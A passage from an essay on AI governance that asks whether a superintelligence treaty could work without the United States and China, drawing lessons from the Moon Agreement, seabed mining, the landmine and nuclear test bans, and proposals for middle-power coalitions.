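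The convention would do little to restrain frontier AI even if both leading states ratified it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that its rules on assessing risks and impacts apply to AI systems in general and do not address the capabilities of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions in that study had negotiated or signed the convention, but none took on a duty aimed at such models by doing so. The convention is therefore a poor test of the warning, which concerns treaties that would require the leading states to give something up.

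Neither leading state has shown much interest in such a treaty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation that July, but did not propose binding limits on frontier models.

Other governments have been more active at the UN. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 39 speeches in the General Assembly's 2023 general debate mentioned AI, compared with two in 2017, and that the Netherlands and South Korea launched a resolution on military AI. It also finds that states take part very unevenly, because their interests and diplomatic capacity differ and because of the UN's procedures. Support for a resolution also does not reliably show who would join a treaty,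 since the superpowers sponsored the Moon Agreement but did not join it.

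## Does the lesson hold for AI?

The Moon Agreement was meant to share future gains from an industry that did not yet exist, whereas a frontier AI treaty would restrain a large existing industry to avoid harm. These differences affect how much the absence of the leading states matters, but some make it matter more and others less.

### How AI differs from lunar mining

When the United States stayed out of the Moon Agreement, parties such as Chile and Austria lost at most a share of future mining revenue, and their people were no less safe. An AI catastrophe, however, could hurt members and non-members alike. A state that joined a treaty and halted its own projects would still suffer if terrorists used a foreign model to design a pathogen, or if the foreign developer lost control of the model.

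Delay is also more dangerous with AI. Lunar mining was decades away, so governments could leave the Moon Agreement alone and return to it once there was a mine to regulate. Companies are already training frontier models, so an AI treaty that took thirty years to attract the leading powers might well come too late.

The existing AI industry also gives the leading states a stronger reason to refuse. American opponents of the Moon Agreement were worried about mines that did not exist yet. A government that joined a strict AI treaty would have to stop work that companies are already doing, and would worry that a rival was carrying on. Opponents of a pause already raise this worry about rivals. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered a call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba,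 whose chief executive had announced a roadmap towards it and more than $53 billion of investment.

On the other hand, the leading states would have more to gain from an AI treaty. Article 11 asked the countries able to mine the Moon to give part of the proceeds to others. Halting a dangerous AI project would protect the country that halted it as well as everyone else, so the American refusal to share lunar profits is weak evidence about whether Washington would accept limits on AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes building this confidence through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two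 governments to trust each other.

Compliance with an AI treaty would be harder to check than compliance with the Moon Agreement, because other countries can watch a rocket launch but not a training run. Scher and colleagues think verification is still practical, since frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors could track.

Countries outside the leading group also have more influence over AI than they had over the Moon. Most parties to the Moon Agreement had nothing that a lunar mining company would need. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that export controls on advanced AI chips rely on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The Netherlands has had little effect on lunar policy as a party to the Moon Agreement, but a Dutch company, ASML, is the only commercial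 supplier of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

Few states are likely to reach the frontier of AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that only well-resourced states in control of AI labs, data centres and chip factories could run the first superintelligence project. A treaty would therefore need only a handful of members to cover most of the danger, but it could hardly work if any of them stayed out.

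### Goals that a single state can defeat

The effect of one state's absence also depends on the treaty's goal. Some goals get closer with each additional participant. Every country that cuts its carbon emissions slows global warming a little, even if its neighbours do nothing. Other goals fail if one capable participant abstains. Smallpox could have spread again from any country where the virus was still circulating, so health workers had to eliminate it everywhere. Economists call eradication a weakest-link problem because the least successful participant determines the result for everyone.

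An agreement to report AI accidents or share safety research could start without the United States or China and would become more useful as other states joined. But an agreement not to build superintelligence fails if even one state able to build it keeps trying. Most countries could stay out of that agreement for years without endangering it, because they can't build superintelligence.

The Moon Agreement's plan to share benefits could have partly worked without every mining state, because one could have joined and shared its profits while another kept its own. A ban on superintelligence is more demanding. It could fail even if most of the leading states joined, because one that stayed out could still try to build it.

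### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration only, that three states develop frontier AI and that each has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that all three avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, which leaves a 27.1 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

| Who joins the treaty and stops | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
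| Nobody | 1 − 0.9³ | 27.1% |
| One frontier state | 1 − 0.9² | 19% |
| Two frontier states | 1 − 0.9 | 10% |
| Seventeen states without frontier AI | 1 − 0.9³ | 27.1% |

Signatures from seventeen non-frontier states, as many as the Moon Agreement has parties, don't reduce the risk because those states weren't adding to it. The first frontier state to join and halt lowers the risk by 8.1 percentage points, the second by a further 9 and the third by a further 10.

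The example leaves out a good deal, starting with the effects of racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that competition between the United States and China encourages both to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of war, for instance if one government fears that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose one state's halt led the other two to race for its place, raising the risk from each to 15 per cent. The total risk would then be 27.75 per cent, slightly higher than before anybody stopped. If the halt instead eased the pressure and lowered the risk from each to 5 per cent, the total would fall to 9.75 per cent. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which makes the second outcome somewhat more plausible if the United States slowed down first.

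The risks may not be independent either. If all three developers relied on the same flawed safety method, they might succeed or fail together. The total risk would then be close to 10 per cent however many of them continued, so one state's halt would barely reduce it.

The last row also assumes that the seventeen states only sign. If they controlled an important part of the chip supply and used it to make the frontier states more careful, they could lower the total risk a great deal. Cutting the risk from each frontier state to 7 per cent would bring the total down to 19.6 per cent, almost as low as if one of the three had stopped. Some of the seventeen might also be able to reach the frontier one day, and their early promise to stay away from it would then have some value.

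### Seabed mining, landmines and nuclear tests

States rewrote parts of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to win over those that had refused it, and several then joined, but the United States did not. President Reagan would not sign because of the rules on seabed mining, and other industrial states also held back. A 1994 agreement met most of their objections. It dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfer of mining technology, and it guaranteed the United States a seat on the council of the International Seabed Authority if it joined. Germany, Japan, Britain and others then became parties to the convention, which now has about 170 parties. The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement, but the full Senate has never voted on it or on the convention.

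The American absence did little visible damage for thirty years, mainly because nobody was mining the deep ocean floor commercially. The authority issued exploration contracts but still has not finished its rules for commercial mining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, an American law from 1980. In January 2026 NOAA, the US ocean agency, issued a rule that lets companies apply at the same time for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit in areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. E&E News' *Feds finalize route for deep-sea mining beyond US waters* described this as setting up a clash with the countries and regulators still working on global rules.

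NOAA has since certified an exploration application from the American arm of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Two conservation groups sued over the decision in September, according to a press release from one of them, the Center for Biological Diversity (*Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a ruling on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The first American exploration leases, awarded in November, are a separate matter. They cover 31.5 million acres of US federal waters (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026), so the government did not need anyone else's agreement.

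The 1994 rewrite brought in most of the industrial states but not the United States, which is now preparing to mine outside the regime. The revised text contained little of what Reagan had objected to, so better wording may not be enough to persuade a reluctant Senate to accept an AI treaty either.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is the strongest case for going ahead without the major powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but any forty ratifications were enough to bring it into force. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) puts its membership at 162 countries. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), 94 parties have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing the weapons.

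The Mine Ban Treaty may also have influenced the United States, which never joined it. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that American forces used banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and that the country made no new ones and supplied none to others until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. But some of this restraint predates the treaty, since the American moratorium on exports began in 1992.

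Much of this progress is now in doubt. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn, citing the security situation near Russia, and Ukraine has declared a suspension that the treaty does not allow. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that sets no geographic limits on American use of landmines. ABC News reported 6,929 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, the most in five years. Myanmar, which is outside the treaty, had more than any other country.

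A ban on landmines still does some good wherever it applies, because a mine that Belgium has destroyed cannot hurt anyone, whatever Russia does. A ban on superintelligence lacks this advantage. Governments are also likely to value advanced AI far more than they valued landmines. The five withdrawals suggest that a norm weakens when the governments that accepted it feel threatened, as governments in an AI race probably would.

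The landmine approach suits narrower rules better. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes that willing states write a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the existing arms talks, where states developing such weapons can block one because decisions require consensus. Its model is the ban on cluster munitions, which 111 states have joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. The paper argues that the ban has made using cluster munitions more damaging to a user's reputation, although both Russia and Ukraine have used them openly.

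Negotiators of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took the opposite approach and required the states that mattered to join before it could enter into force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. This rule in effect gave India, one of the 44, a veto, and India announced before the treaty opened for signature that it would not sign. More than 170 states have ratified, but thirty years later nine of the 44 are still missing, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty enters into force, its organisation cannot carry out on-site inspections.

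The test ban has had some effect anyway. Its monitoring stations operate around the world, and between 1999 and the end of 2025 only North Korea announced a nuclear test explosion. An AI treaty could reduce the risk of deadlock by naming very few states whose ratification is required. The Outer Space Treaty named three, and the MIRI draft is built around two. But each named state can still delay the treaty indefinitely.

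### Could middle powers go first?

Middle powers could instead start a treaty without the United States and China and try to make staying out a disadvantage. None of them can match American or Chinese AI alone, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can keep meaningful control over their own technology. Their strongest tool is probably the chip supply chain. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) considers leverage over supply-chain chokepoints valuable in almost every future it examines. But the article is mainly about protecting these countries' own access to AI, and using the same leverage to stop American development would be much more hostile.

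Middle powers also control access to their markets. Companies that want European customers have to comply with the EU's AI Act, but lawyers and researchers disagree about how far this changes what developers do elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. It also reports an argument that signatories to the EU's code of practice will follow its safety measures worldwide, because the measures apply to the model itself and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The paper also cites practitioners who expect voluntary commitments to gradually become shared tests and market expectations that work much like regulation. Leading states could then adopt norms they did not help write.

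*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement that could start without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and at least 20 per cent of its population. The main terms are:

- Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software, and would restrict imports of AI services from non-members.
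- They would punish dangerous AI research outside an agreed verification system, with penalties that rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
- In extreme cases they would treat such research as equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would set the penalty for crossing each red line in advance, and all members would act together so that no single country bore the retaliation alone. As the coalition grew, each superpower could weaken its rivals by joining, and the last superpower outside would face isolation.

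The threshold is much higher than the Moon Agreement's five ratifications. That treaty's 17 parties would not meet it, since they have roughly a tenth of the world's people and slightly less than a tenth of its output. The European Union and India together probably would. But the threshold doesn't take chip production into account. A coalition could meet it without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, and would then have much less to withhold from American and Chinese developers.

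Sceptics reply that the middle powers are the dependent ones. In June 2026 the US government told the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company announced access to Mythos for fifteen partner countries. Washington later lifted the restriction, but Winter-Levy saw the episode as a reminder that much of the world relies on American decisions for frontier AI. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman similarly describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent and expects AI to make this worse. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their security, and American companies are among the biggest customers for their chips.

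Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, argued in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* His government would benefit from dealing with these countries separately, but his point is serious. Washington could offer one member a security guarantee and threaten another with tariffs, and the export controls could be ruined if a single major chip supplier defected. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* sets out the criticism of the analyst Anton Leicht, who doubts that any international instrument can bind an American government that treats control over AI development as a strategic imperative. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

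Supporters of the coalition plan accept part of this. They think that diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if the coalition forms early, but that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. At that point the coalition would have only the self-defence clause left, and its threat to use force against a nuclear-armed state would not be very credible.

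Middle powers have so far done little that would prepare them for such a confrontation. Across the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping study, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires a developer to have its models evaluated. The study suggests that governments can close such gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. This would do little to restrain American or Chinese developers, but governments could do it without any other state's consent, and a later treaty could draw on the resulting laws and testing bodies.
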